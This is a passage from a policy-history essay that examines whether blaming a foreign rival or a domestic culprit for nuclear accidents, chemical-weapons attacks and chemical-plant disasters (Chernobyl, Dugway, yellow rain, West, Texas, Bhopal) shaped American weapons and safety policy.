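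Three Mile Island is a weaker example of regulation killing an industry than lc's forum post suggests. Before the accident, electricity demand was growing more slowly than companies expected, reactor costs had been rising for years, and companies had almost stopped ordering reactors. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1979. New safety requirements made the plants already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. Carter refused to give up on nuclear power, arguing that the revolution in Iran had shown the danger of relying on imported oil. He therefore treated a foreign threat as reason enough to keep the industry, but the industry still faced new rules.

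### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union, the West's rival, had built the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on April 26, 1986. The explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Moscow said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation two days later. Neighbouring countries could blame the Soviet government both for the accident and for failing to warn them.

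The two international agreements that followed that September were conventions negotiated at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One required countries to give early notice of an accident that might affect their neighbours, and the other arranged for countries to help each other. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which its lawyers could build on. Chernobyl also met most of the five conditions for an international agreement. Neither convention limited how a country could design or run its reactors, which may help to explain why everyone agreed so quickly.

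American officials and power companies stressed how different the Soviet design was. Its power could surge when cooling water boiled away, and it had no strong containment building like those around American commercial reactors. These differences were real, and they also gave the industry a convenient reason to oppose new rules. An NRC study completed in 1989 concluded that the accident required no immediate changes to the rules for designing or running American commercial reactors.

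The NRC even loosened one set of rules after Chernobyl. In September 1986 Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, cited the accident when he refused to submit evacuation plans for Seabrook, a new plant just over the border in New Hampshire. The NRC responded in 1987 by changing its rules to let a company get a licence with its own emergency plan when a state refused to take part. The dispute was over who could block a plant, so the change does not mean that the NRC thought evacuation mattered less. Still, it is hard to imagine the NRC making the same change a year after Three Mile Island.

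The foreign design was harder to blame at Hanford, in Washington State. The N Reactor there made plutonium for weapons and supplied steam for generating electricity. Like Chernobyl's reactor, it used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to cool it, and it had no full containment building. The Department of Energy owned it, so the NRC did not license it. The energy secretary, John Herrington, soon asked outside experts to review its safety. The department shut it down for improvements in January 1987, decided in 1988 to put it on standby, and never restarted it.

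Herrington's department had argued that the N Reactor was safer than Chernobyl's, with some justification, since its power would not surge in the same way if its cooling water boiled. By 1988 the reactor was nearly 25 years old and the government needed less new plutonium, so safety was only part of the reason for closing it. But the department probably would not have shut it as early as 1987 without Chernobyl. Congress also created an independent board in 1988 to oversee safety at the department's weapons plants, several of which had their own problems.

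Blaming a foreign country did a good deal to protect American reactors, but it did much less for the one that most resembled the foreign reactor. The comparison with Three Mile Island is imperfect because American regulators had been tightening their rules since 1979, so there may have been less left to fix by 1986.

Blame for Chernobyl also shifted over time. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase its power as they went in. But Soviet engineers had begun to modify their other reactors of the same type soon after the accident, while officials were still blaming the operators in public. If policy followed the accepted culprit, those changes should have come after the blame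 shifted to the design. The engineers seem to have acted on what they knew about the cause rather than on their government's public explanation.

### The count

The table shows how well the American response to each shock fits the claim. A case fits if the response was mainly what the claim predicts, and is mixed if an important part of the response was the opposite.

| Shock | Main public blame | What followed in the United States | Prepared earlier? | Result |
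|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Soviet Union | More production plants and a hydrogen bomb programme | The plants were, but the bomb was only a slow research project | Fits |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | American government | Continued testing and more warheads, then a moratorium after four years | No | Mixed |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet Union | New agencies, more money for missiles and education, then a testing moratorium | The education bill was | Mixed |
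| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Soviet Union | The hotline and a partial test ban, while an existing build-up continued | Largely | Misfit |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | American operator, manufacturer and regulator | Stricter rules and an industry inspection body | Only partly | Fits |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet operators and design | Two conventions and few new rules for commercial reactors, but the N Reactor closed | The conventions were, in part | Mixed |

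That makes two fits, one misfit and three mixed cases. The count depends on which shock is credited with the 1958 moratorium, so the moratorium does not have its own row. If the moratorium was entirely a delayed response to Castle Bravo, Sputnik becomes a fit. If only responses within two years of a shock count, Castle Bravo becomes a misfit.

The weapons cases give little support to the idea that whom people blame determines whether a government builds more weapons or limits them. The arsenal grew after all four shocks, including the one blamed on the American government, and limits on testing came within about a year of two of the three blamed on Moscow. The two reactor accidents fit the claim better, since the domestic one led to far more regulation of American power companies. In 1979 the regulator could act against a domestic company, but in 1954 the government would have had to regulate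 its own weapons programme when it was afraid of falling behind.

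## Chemical weapons: retaliation, renunciation and disarmament

The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, though it still has thousands of nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons are a useful test of the claim because the government eventually limited its own weapons after crises with quite different culprits.

### Ypres and the Allied response

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened about 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards soldiers who had no masks. The cloud was 6 km wide and 1 km deep, according to the Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*. In *Sir John French on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), the British commander accused the Germans of ignoring the customs of civilised war. Germany replied that France had used gas first, which was true only of tear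 gas.

Five months later, at Loos, the British released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders, closely imitating the German attack. Some of it blew back on their own trenches. Both sides later used phosgene and mustard gas. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the number of victims at about half a million. The United States created a Chemical Warfare Service in 1918.

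No other case in this history shows a government blaming a rival and building the same weapon so quickly. But an army facing gas without any of its own would probably want some even if it felt no anger. Charles Fergusson, a British corps commander, called gas cowardly but thought the army had to copy the enemy if it could not win otherwise. Blame probably mattered more as a justification than as a motive. The great powers had promised in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, and the Allies could now say that Germany had broken the rules first.

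### From banning German gas to banning gas

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas but put no such limit on the victors. Six years later, in June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol that prohibited its parties from using chemical and bacteriological weapons. By then every major army on the Western Front had used gas, so it was hard to keep treating its use as a German crime.

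The Geneva Protocol left governments free to make and stockpile chemical weapons, and many reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, argues that the protocol nevertheless prepared the way for complete bans decades later, because it made these methods of war illegitimate.

The US Senate did not approve even this protocol. Its Foreign Relations Committee recommended it in 1926, but the full Senate never voted on it. NTI, an organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, attributes the failure to lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, a historical account of the campaign, adds that General Amos Fries, the service's chief, had the support of the American Chemical Society and several veterans' groups. It finds the veterans' support the most surprising, since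 many of them had faced gas themselves. Supporters of gas argued that it was relatively humane because it killed a much smaller share of its casualties than bullets and shells did.

Hardly anyone in the debate over the Geneva Protocol still blamed Germany. The United States had set up the Chemical Warfare Service to fight a war in which Germany had introduced lethal gas, and by 1926 the service was lobbying to protect its own future. President Truman withdrew the protocol from the Senate in 1947.

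### The sheep at Dugway

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, about 30 miles from Dugway Proving Ground, where the Army tested chemical and biological weapons. Scientists at first suspected poisonous plants, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024), and the Army said it had run no recent hazardous tests. A week later, on March 21, Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a military document showing that an aircraft had sprayed VX, a nerve agent, the day before the sheep began to die.

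According to *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026), federal scientists collected water, grass, blood and liver from the area and found compounds identical to the Army's VX. About 6,400 sheep died, and another 600 were so badly hurt that they had to be slaughtered. The Army paid compensation but did not accept responsibility. *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), the conservative Heritage Foundation's case for new chemical weapons, still called the evidence against the Army shaky.

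The sheep deaths alone did not produce a law. Almost a year later, Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw an NBC report about the sheep and began pressing for hearings, which opened in May 1969, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The hearings drew attention to an Army plan to carry thousands of tons of old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. In July, a nerve-agent leak at an American base on Okinawa exposed about two dozen people. Congress passed its restrictions that November. The U.S. Code (1994) still contained rules on transporting these weapons, testing them in the open air and disposing of them, including requirements to notify Congress and state governors.

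This regulated the culprit's own conduct and closely matched the complaint. Unlike the people harmed most by the Castle Bravo fallout, the Utah ranchers had a senator, and the trains would have passed through many congressional districts.

On November 25, 1969, six days after the restrictions became law, President Nixon went much further by renouncing all use of biological weapons and ordering the military to destroy them. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make. But he promised only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first. The Army therefore kept the nerve agent that had killed the sheep but had to give up biological weapons, which had nothing to do with the Dugway incident. That is hard to explain if blame for the sheep deaths was Nixon's main reason.

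### Why Nixon gave up germs and kept gas

Military value explains the choice of weapon better. Officials considered biological weapons unpredictable and slow to work, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not need them to deter an attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In the restraint model, the loss from holding back alone (L) was therefore small, so restraint was attractive even if the Soviet Union might cheat. It did cheat, secretly running a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

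Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it reached fruition after 25 years, which weakens the case that the weapons had low military value. But effective weapons can also be a reason for restraint. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who advised the government, argued that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear bombs.

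The Vietnam War also gave Nixon a diplomatic reason to renounce biological weapons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, and other governments were accusing the United States of chemical warfare. The renunciation could win some goodwill abroad with little military sacrifice. The Heritage Foundation argues that Nixon mistakenly believed the Soviet Union was serious about a ban, and that this belief mattered more than public concern. The foundation wanted to restart chemical weapons production, so it had a reason to describe restraint as a misjudgment of Soviet intentions.

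Public concern still seems to have affected the timing. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of the programmes in April 1969, partly because he worried about how the public saw them. Dugway probably helped bring the subject to Nixon's attention, and germ weapons were then the easiest to give up because they had little value.

Nixon also sent the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate in 1970. The State Department papers recommended reserving the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, but not biological ones. Time reported a "hitch" in the accompanying statement, which was that the administration did not think the protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides it was using in Vietnam. Senators would not approve the protocol on those terms. President Ford later gave up the first use of herbicides in war and most wartime uses of tear gas. The United States ratified the protocol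 in January 1975, nearly half a century after signing it.

The Army, meanwhile, had stopped making chemical weapons but planned to resume with binary weapons, which were safer. A binary weapon keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until the shell or bomb is in flight, when they mix to form a nerve agent. The fear of leaks after Dugway had brought the Army new rules, but it had also given the Army a reason to develop these weapons.

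### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of poison attacks in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce, to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. If true, the attacks would have been the first military use of toxins, and the Soviet Union would have breached both the Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*).

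Most of the witnesses were Hmong refugees from Laos, many from communities that had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War. They described aircraft dropping a yellow liquid that sounded like rain on their roofs, after which people vomited blood and died. By the American count, 260 such incidents had killed at least 6,500 people in Laos by the end of 1981. The physical evidence Haig mentioned was part of a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found three mycotoxins. The same laboratory later reported toxins in blood and urine from people who said they had been attacked.

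In January 1982, a British government scientist discovered that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. That November, American officials told reporters that the pollen was part of the weapon and would help keep the poison in a victim's lungs, and one official called it a "very clever, clever mixture."

In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) explain how this theory collapsed. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. A weapon from a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. When Meselson's group described the spots to Thomas Seeley, who had studied bees in Thailand, he said they were bee faeces. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist watched wild honeybees leave their nests, fly almost out of sight and drop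 hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. In 1976, Chinese villagers had mistaken a similar shower for poison from aircraft.

The toxin results also proved unreliable. The US Army's laboratory found no mycotoxins in 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories also found none. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same toxins, so traces could have contaminated its samples. A 1987 American military intelligence report found that the laboratory had also reported toxins in 24 of 146 control subjects who were supposed to be unexposed.

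Between 1983 and 1986 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments questioned refugees again, this time checking one account against another. A man who had said he saw attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. A resistance leader who had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks supposedly happened had never seen one.

Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker reports that a Navy researcher found they vanish from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But Minnesota's strongest positive result came from a sample that reached the laboratory seven months after the alleged attack, so rapid breakdown would count against that result too. The University of Chicago's *Katz and Singer Yellow Rain* (2022) objects that bees can explain only the yellow material, and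 refugees also described other colours. Meselson and Robinson answer that smoke markers, tear gas and phosphorus were in use at the time. Britain, Canada and France publicly supported the American charge, and the United States has never withdrawn it, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021). The evidence is nonetheless strongly against toxin warfare, though some refugees may well have been attacked with tear gas.

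### Which came first, the charge or the campaign?

When Haig spoke, the Reagan administration wanted to resume making chemical weapons. Critics accused it of using yellow rain to win support, which Boin and colleagues call crisis exploitation. But the campaign to resume production had begun before Haig made his accusation.

| Year | Campaign for binary weapons | Yellow rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The Army asks for money for a factory, and Congress refuses | No reports yet |
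| 1975 | Congress refuses again | First refugee reports from Laos |
| 1979 | President Carter is not asking for a factory | The State Department protests to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union |
| 1980 | Congress adds $3.15 million for a factory without a request from Carter | The State Department publishes a long collection of allegations |
| 1981 | Congress adds $20 million for the factory | Haig makes his accusation |
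| 1982 | Reagan certifies that production is essential, but Congress refuses the money | British scientists find pollen |
| 1983 | The Senate approves production twice, but the House opposes it | Scientists propose the bee explanation |
| 1985 | Congress agrees, with conditions | The joint team privately reports that it cannot support the charge |
| 1987 | Production begins | Military intelligence finds toxins reported in unexposed people |

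The Army made its first request seven years before Haig's speech and about a year before the first refugee reports. It is less clear what led to the 1980 vote. Biddle says in *Restocking the Chemical Arsenal* that Congress provided the money without public debate, but by then the Carter administration had been protesting about Soviet poisons for a year. Those protests may have helped secure the money, although legislators were also worried about the size of the Soviet chemical arsenal.

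Haig's charge persuaded Congress to condemn the attacks. The Senate voted 92 to 0 to do so on September 30, 1981, according to Bowman (1983), a report by Congress's research service. Bowman found that the administration had not formally linked yellow rain to binary weapons, though the allegations might have influenced its position. In February 1982 Reagan certified that making the weapons was essential to the national interest, which the law required before production could start. The same Congress then refused to fund the shells.

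Senator David Durenberger of Minnesota, where many Hmong refugees had settled, accepted the yellow rain accusation but still opposed the new chemical weapons. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1982), he said that the refugees could testify to what Vietnam was doing with yellow rain. He argued that the victims had been attacked partly because they couldn't strike back, whereas the United States already had a large chemical stockpile. He wanted better protective suits, more training and negotiations on a ban. Bowman also reports the argument that making the new weapons would weaken America's standing to criticise the Soviet Union.

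The law passed after the Dugway accident also helped the opponents. The Army had not tested complete binary weapons with live agent in the open air, and after 1969 the law made such tests difficult. Saul Hormats, a former Army development director, estimated that without them 20% to 30% of the shells and half of the bombs would fail. The Army rejected his figures.

In July 1983 the Senate split evenly on producing chemical weapons, and Vice President George Bush broke the tie in favour. NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas* reported that he did so again that November, when the vote was 46 to 46. The votes were so close that the yellow rain accusation could have mattered by changing one senator's mind. However, the Heritage Foundation complained that year that the administration faced the same group of opponents who had fought new chemical weapons throughout the 1970s, so the accusation had evidently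 not converted many of them.

Congress finally agreed in 1985, when the scientific case for yellow rain was much weaker than in 1981. Reagan (1985) based his appeal on the poor state of the stockpile and the need to deter a Soviet attack. A year later, *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, from AUSA, an association that supports the Army, argued that Moscow would not give up its advantage unless the United States rebuilt its own arsenal. These arguments depended on Soviet strength and could have been made without the yellow rain allegations.

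Meselson's position needs the same scrutiny as Haig's, because he had a policy reason to doubt the charge. In May 1982, before he helped to develop the bee explanation, he told the Senate that the United States already had enough chemical shells for 30 days of full-scale war in Europe (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Binary Chemical Weapons*, 1983). The difference is that laboratories of governments that supported the charge confirmed his main findings.

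### Halabja and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just entered. The attack killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people, mostly civilians, and photographs of the dead caused revulsion around the world. The United States at first suggested that Iran might share the blame, and in May the UN Security Council condemned chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war without naming Iraq as the culprit. In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris and called for a complete ban on chemical weapons.

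Negotiators had been working on such a ban since 1980. The Federation of American Scientists records that Bush presented an American draft in April 1984, a few months after his second tie-breaking vote for nerve gas. Halabja made the talks more urgent, but the Cold War had been the main obstacle. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of intrusive inspections in 1987, before the attack. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2002) lists two later agreements between the superpowers, a September 1989 memorandum and a June 1990 deal to destroy stocks.

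The United States kept making binary weapons for about two years after Halabja. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, promised to stop production, destroy the whole stockpile and never use chemical weapons for any reason. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It bans making and possessing the weapons as well as using them, and it allows inspectors to check compliance.

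The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued for keeping an American stockpile to deter Russia, Iraq and North Korea. The Senate approved the convention anyway in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26. The main American chemical manufacturers' association supported it. The industry had helped to block a much weaker treaty in 1926, but its reputation had suffered since the 1984 disaster at Bhopal.

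Halabja is a modest counterexample to the claim. People blamed a foreign state and the accusers accepted limits on themselves, but the talks were already under way, and American production stopped only after relations with Moscow improved. Iraq's own disarmament came after it invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 Gulf War.

### Ghouta

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other estimates were much lower. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, while Russia blamed the rebels.

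President Obama threatened air strikes, then asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the convention in September, and within a year international teams had removed or destroyed most of the roughly 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared. It had not declared everything, and a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

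Russia and the United States made this deal without agreeing on the culprit. The deal imposed no new limits on the accusers, who were already bound by the convention. Ghouta therefore shows that a government can respond to a foreign attack by disarming the attacker, which is easier than restraining itself.

### A weaker enemy or an unwanted weapon?

The United States did not need new chemical weapons to match Iraq and Syria, which were much weaker. Another explanation for not building them is that the accusers no longer wanted chemical weapons. Both explanations are usually true at once, so the cases that help tell them apart are those where only one is true.

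| | Accuser still wanted the weapon | Accuser had given it up |
|---|---|---|
| Accused was a comparable or stronger rival | Britain copied Germany in 1915; the United States slowly resumed production in the 1980s; Iran began producing chemical weapons during its war with Iraq | Britain blamed Russia in 2018 and did not build chemical weapons |
| Accused was much weaker | The United States kept producing after Halabja while negotiating a ban | The United States pressed Syria to disarm in 2013 |

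Iran's response supports the first explanation. Iran and the United States both blamed Iraq's government, but Iraq was gassing Iranian soldiers, and Iran later admitted that it had made its own chemical weapons late in the war. Iran seems to have found the weapons worth having because a comparable enemy was using them against it.

The 2018 case supports the second. In March that year someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Both survived, but a local woman later died after coming into contact with the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, a nuclear power with far larger armed forces. Britain expelled 23 diplomats and promised £48 million for a chemical defence centre, but no serious politician proposed making nerve gas. The following year the convention's members, including Russia,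 added Novichok agents to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals.

Salisbury was a small attack, so it cannot show what Britain would do if a rival used nerve gas on thousands of its soldiers. But the accused was a powerful rival, and the response was still defence and tighter rules. This suggests that a government's response depends more on whether it wants the weapon than on how strong the accused is. Whether it wants the weapon depends partly on its rivals. The United States gave up chemical weapons only after the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of its own, and when American nuclear and conventional weapons could be relied on to deter anyone who cheated.

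## Chemical plants: what happens when an accident is relabelled a crime

The events compared in the nuclear and chemical weapons cases differed in much more than their culprits. Re-attribution mostly avoids this problem because the event stays the same, although other things, including the president, can still change before policy does.

The chemical industry offers several cases of this kind, but the alternative culprit is always an arsonist, a disgruntled worker or a terrorist. Even when the terrorists are foreign, nobody responds by racing to produce more chemicals. The cases are therefore useful for testing whether moving blame away from a company weakens regulation, but not whether blaming a rival makes a government build faster.

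### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, a small town near Waco. About 20 minutes later, the ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and left a crater 93 feet wide, according to *From West, Texas, to Washington, DC* (Paulson, 2026). The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders. A month later, officials ruled the cause "undetermined" and said they could not exclude a deliberate fire (The Texas Tribune, 2013). They never formally declared it an accident, but the federal government treated it as an industrial safety problem.

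In an executive order that August, President Obama told several departments to review the rules for chemical plants. The most important of these was the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires about 12,500 facilities that hold listed chemicals to plan for accidental releases. Environmental groups and unions had already petitioned the EPA in July 2012, nine months before the explosion, to require safer technology wherever it was feasible. They cited both accidents and terrorist attacks, according to *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the rule that eventually followed.

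The EPA proposed its new rule in March 2016. On May 11, two days before public comment closed, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that somebody had set the fire on purpose. After more than 400 interviews and a series of laboratory tests, the agency said it had eliminated every viable accidental or natural cause, according to DTN's *West Fire 'A Criminal Act'* (2016). It had no suspect and offered a $50,000 reward. Officials said the fire was not terrorism, according to the ABA Journal's *Fertilizer plant explosion and fire that killed 15 in Texas in 2013*.

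Eight months later, with Obama still in office, the EPA published the final rule anyway. After a serious release, a company would have to look for the root cause and pay for an independent safety audit. Paper mills, refineries and chemical manufacturers would have to study whether they could use safer chemicals or processes, but would not have to adopt them. Companies would also have to practise for emergencies with local responders and give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked.

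The EPA acknowledged the arson finding in the final rule and kept its main accident-prevention measures. This is the best evidence in the case, because the culprit had changed but the president, the agency and the proposal were the same. However, Donald Trump had won the election in November, and officials who wanted to finish the rule before he took office had a strong reason not to reopen it.

The 2017 rule was also an odd response to West, because it did not cover ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) had made three recommendations to the EPA after the explosion, but the agency planned no immediate action on fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate. Texas did more about the chemical itself, passing a law in 2015 that required dealers to keep it away from combustible material and allowed fire marshals to inspect their stores.

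### Did somebody set the fire?

ATF never announced any direct evidence of arson, such as traces of petrol or a witness who saw someone light the fire. It seems to have concluded that the fire was deliberate because no accidental cause survived its tests. Fire investigators call this reasoning by elimination "negative corpus". The National Fire Protection Association, whose guide is the standard reference in the field, had rejected the method in 2011 because it produces hypotheses that nobody can test.

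CSB (2018) made this its main objection. Its investigators had worked at the site with ATF and the Texas fire marshal's office, and it reported that several members of both agencies had told them there was no sign of a crime. The board had its own reasons to resist the finding. It investigates accidents and would have had to hand a crime over to the police, and it had been asking the EPA for stricter rules since at least 2014. But its criticism of the method relies on guidance written before the explosion, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

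On the tenth anniversary of the explosion, ATF was still calling the fire arson and nobody had collected the reward, according to *West Fertilizer* (Barab, 2023). At the time of the explosion, Jordan Barab was a senior official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety.

Even if ATF is right, arson explains the fire but not the explosion. Ammonium nitrate does not normally explode in a small fire. The most likely explanation is that intense heat melted the fertiliser and that soot, seeds or other material contaminated it. The company kept it in wooden bins near other combustible goods, in a building with poor ventilation and no sprinklers. Barab argues that with concrete bins and proper fire protection, the building might have burned without exploding, however the fire started. Someone who accepts the arson finding can still blame the company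 for most of the deaths and support the same safety rules as before.

This makes West a weaker test than it first appears. ATF named an additional culprit without clearing the original one, and it could not identify the new culprit or establish a motive. *Explosion Victims Question Arson Ruling*, by Douglas and Allen, reports that some of the people harmed doubted there had been an arsonist at all. But according to Facilities Management Advisor, most parties to the debate over the rule accepted ATF's conclusion. If so, the official culprit had changed for the people who mattered most to the policy, and they could use that change if they wanted to.

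### One finding and four changes of policy

The Trump administration did use ATF's finding to delay the rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to reconsider a rule when somebody raises an important objection that was impractical to raise during the comment period. An objection based on ATF's late announcement fitted this description well. An industry coalition petitioned for reconsideration in February 2017, and the EPA agreed in March, partly because of the timing of the finding. The EPA first suspended the rule for three months, the longest the law allowed, and then postponed it for another 20 months.

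The D.C. Circuit appeals court struck down the longer delay in August 2018. It pointed out that the EPA had cited many accidents besides West in support of the rule, including a refinery explosion in Washington State and a fatal fire at a chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana. It also thought arson was a poor reason to postpone measures that would help emergency responders, who need to know what is in a building however the fire started. Responders were 12 of the 15 people killed at West.

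The EPA then changed the rule itself, as the court had said it could. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) repealed the requirements for independent audits, root-cause investigations and studies of safer technology. The agency kept most of the provisions on emergency planning and exercises, saying that West had shown the need for them, but set later deadlines.

EPA's *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) lists the arson finding among the reasons for the change, along with cost, security and the need to coordinate with OSHA. The repeal would save about $88 million a year, $70 million of it from dropping the safer-technology studies. From 2007 to 2016, at least 90% of the regulated facilities reported no accidents, and fewer than 2% had nearly half of all accidents. The EPA concluded that it should concentrate on the worst plants and leave the others alone. It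 also said that data from states and localities with similar programmes did not show that those programmes had reduced accidents. These arguments about cost and accident rates do not depend on who started the fire in West.

The fact sheet also says that no version of the rule would have applied to the ammonium nitrate at West. This is true, but it makes the arson finding an even weaker reason for repeal, because if the rule could not have prevented the explosion anyway, the cause of the fire is little evidence of whether the rule was any good. Facilities Management Advisor quotes the argument for reopening the rule, which was that West had been prominent in the decisions behind it. That is a reasonable complaint about how the Obama administration had promoted the rule, but it is a poor argument against the rule itself.

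The rule has continued to change while the official cause of the fire has stayed the same.

| Date | President | Official cause of the fire | EPA's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Obama | Undetermined | Proposal for stricter rules |
| January 2017 | Obama | Arson | Adoption of the rules |
| December 2019 | Trump | Arson | Repeal of the main prevention measures |
| March 2024 | Biden | Arson | Restoration and expansion of the measures |
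| February 2026 | Trump | Arson | Proposal to cut them again |

The Biden rule brought back safer-technology studies, independent audits and root-cause investigations. It required companies to consider natural hazards such as floods, and gave some employees authority to stop dangerous work. It still left out ammonium nitrate, which about 1,300 American facilities store, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and published its proposal in February 2026. The proposal would drop the safer-technology studies for existing processes but keep them for new facilities. It would either abolish the independent audits or require one only after two accidents in five years.

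The EPA's revisions were still a proposal in August 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The 2024 rule remains in force for now, but many of its requirements do not take effect until 2027, so companies could be freed from them before ever having to comply. CSB (2026) objects that the EPA calls the measures unproven but would remove them before anyone could find out whether they work.

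The debate is also no longer mainly about West. The EPA's main stated reasons in 2026 are avoiding duplication, aligning with OSHA's rules and reducing unnecessary burdens. The board can cite newer accidents, including three releases at a Honeywell plant in Geismar between 2021 and 2024, one of which killed a worker.

The party in power explains the direction of the rule much better than who or what was officially blamed. Paulson notes that every administration since Obama's has amended the programme, with Democrats adding requirements and Republicans removing them. In January 2017 the new administration postponed the chemical rule along with 29 other EPA rules, before the industry coalition had filed its petition. It would very probably have tried to weaken the rule even if ATF had never called the fire arson. The arson finding may have made the three-month suspension easier to justify,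 and it gave the agency another argument for repeal.

This fits the sceptics' prediction that opponents of new rules would welcome the announcement and few people would change sides. The Chemical Safety Board asked for stricter rules both before and after it. Blame may still have mattered earlier. The explosion put chemical safety on Obama's agenda when most people thought a company was at fault, and we can't know whether he would have issued the same order if an arsonist had confessed that week. Changing who was blamed had much less effect once the order had produced a draft.

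### Bhopal and the unnamed saboteur

A much worse disaster has a similarly disputed origin. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The two reacted violently, and about 40 tons of poisonous gas spread over the city. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and some later estimates exceed 15,000. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian subsidiary that ran the plant.

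Union Carbide suggested in March 1985 that somebody might have let the water in deliberately. By the summer of 1986 it was blaming a disgruntled employee, whom it did not name. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant for the company, gave the fullest version of this theory in 1988. He argued that the worker had removed a pressure gauge and attached a hose to the tank, probably to spoil the chemical and without knowing how many people it would kill. Kalelkar cited a missing gauge, altered logbooks and witnesses who remembered a hose nearby. He also argued that water could not have reached the tank by the route other investigators proposed.

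According to that competing account, workers had been washing out pipes without first inserting a metal disc to isolate them, and the water leaked through faulty valves into the tank. Experts still disagree about whether enough water could have travelled that far. But the sabotage theory depends heavily on interviews that the company's investigators conducted long after the event, and Union Carbide had a financial reason to prefer it. The company never had to prove the theory at trial, because it settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former officials of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

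As at West, a deliberate act would explain only how the disaster began. One angry employee with a hose should not have been able to poison a city, but the plant stored a very large amount of a chemical known to react with water. Managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep it cool, the tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment for neutralising the gas could not handle so much of it.

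In the United States, the disaster led to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed in October 1986. It required local committees to plan for chemical emergencies and companies to disclose which hazardous chemicals they held. Many manufacturers also had to report each year how much toxic material they released. The House had supported a broad version of this reporting requirement by only 212 votes to 211 in December 1985, so a slightly more persuasive sabotage story might have changed the result.

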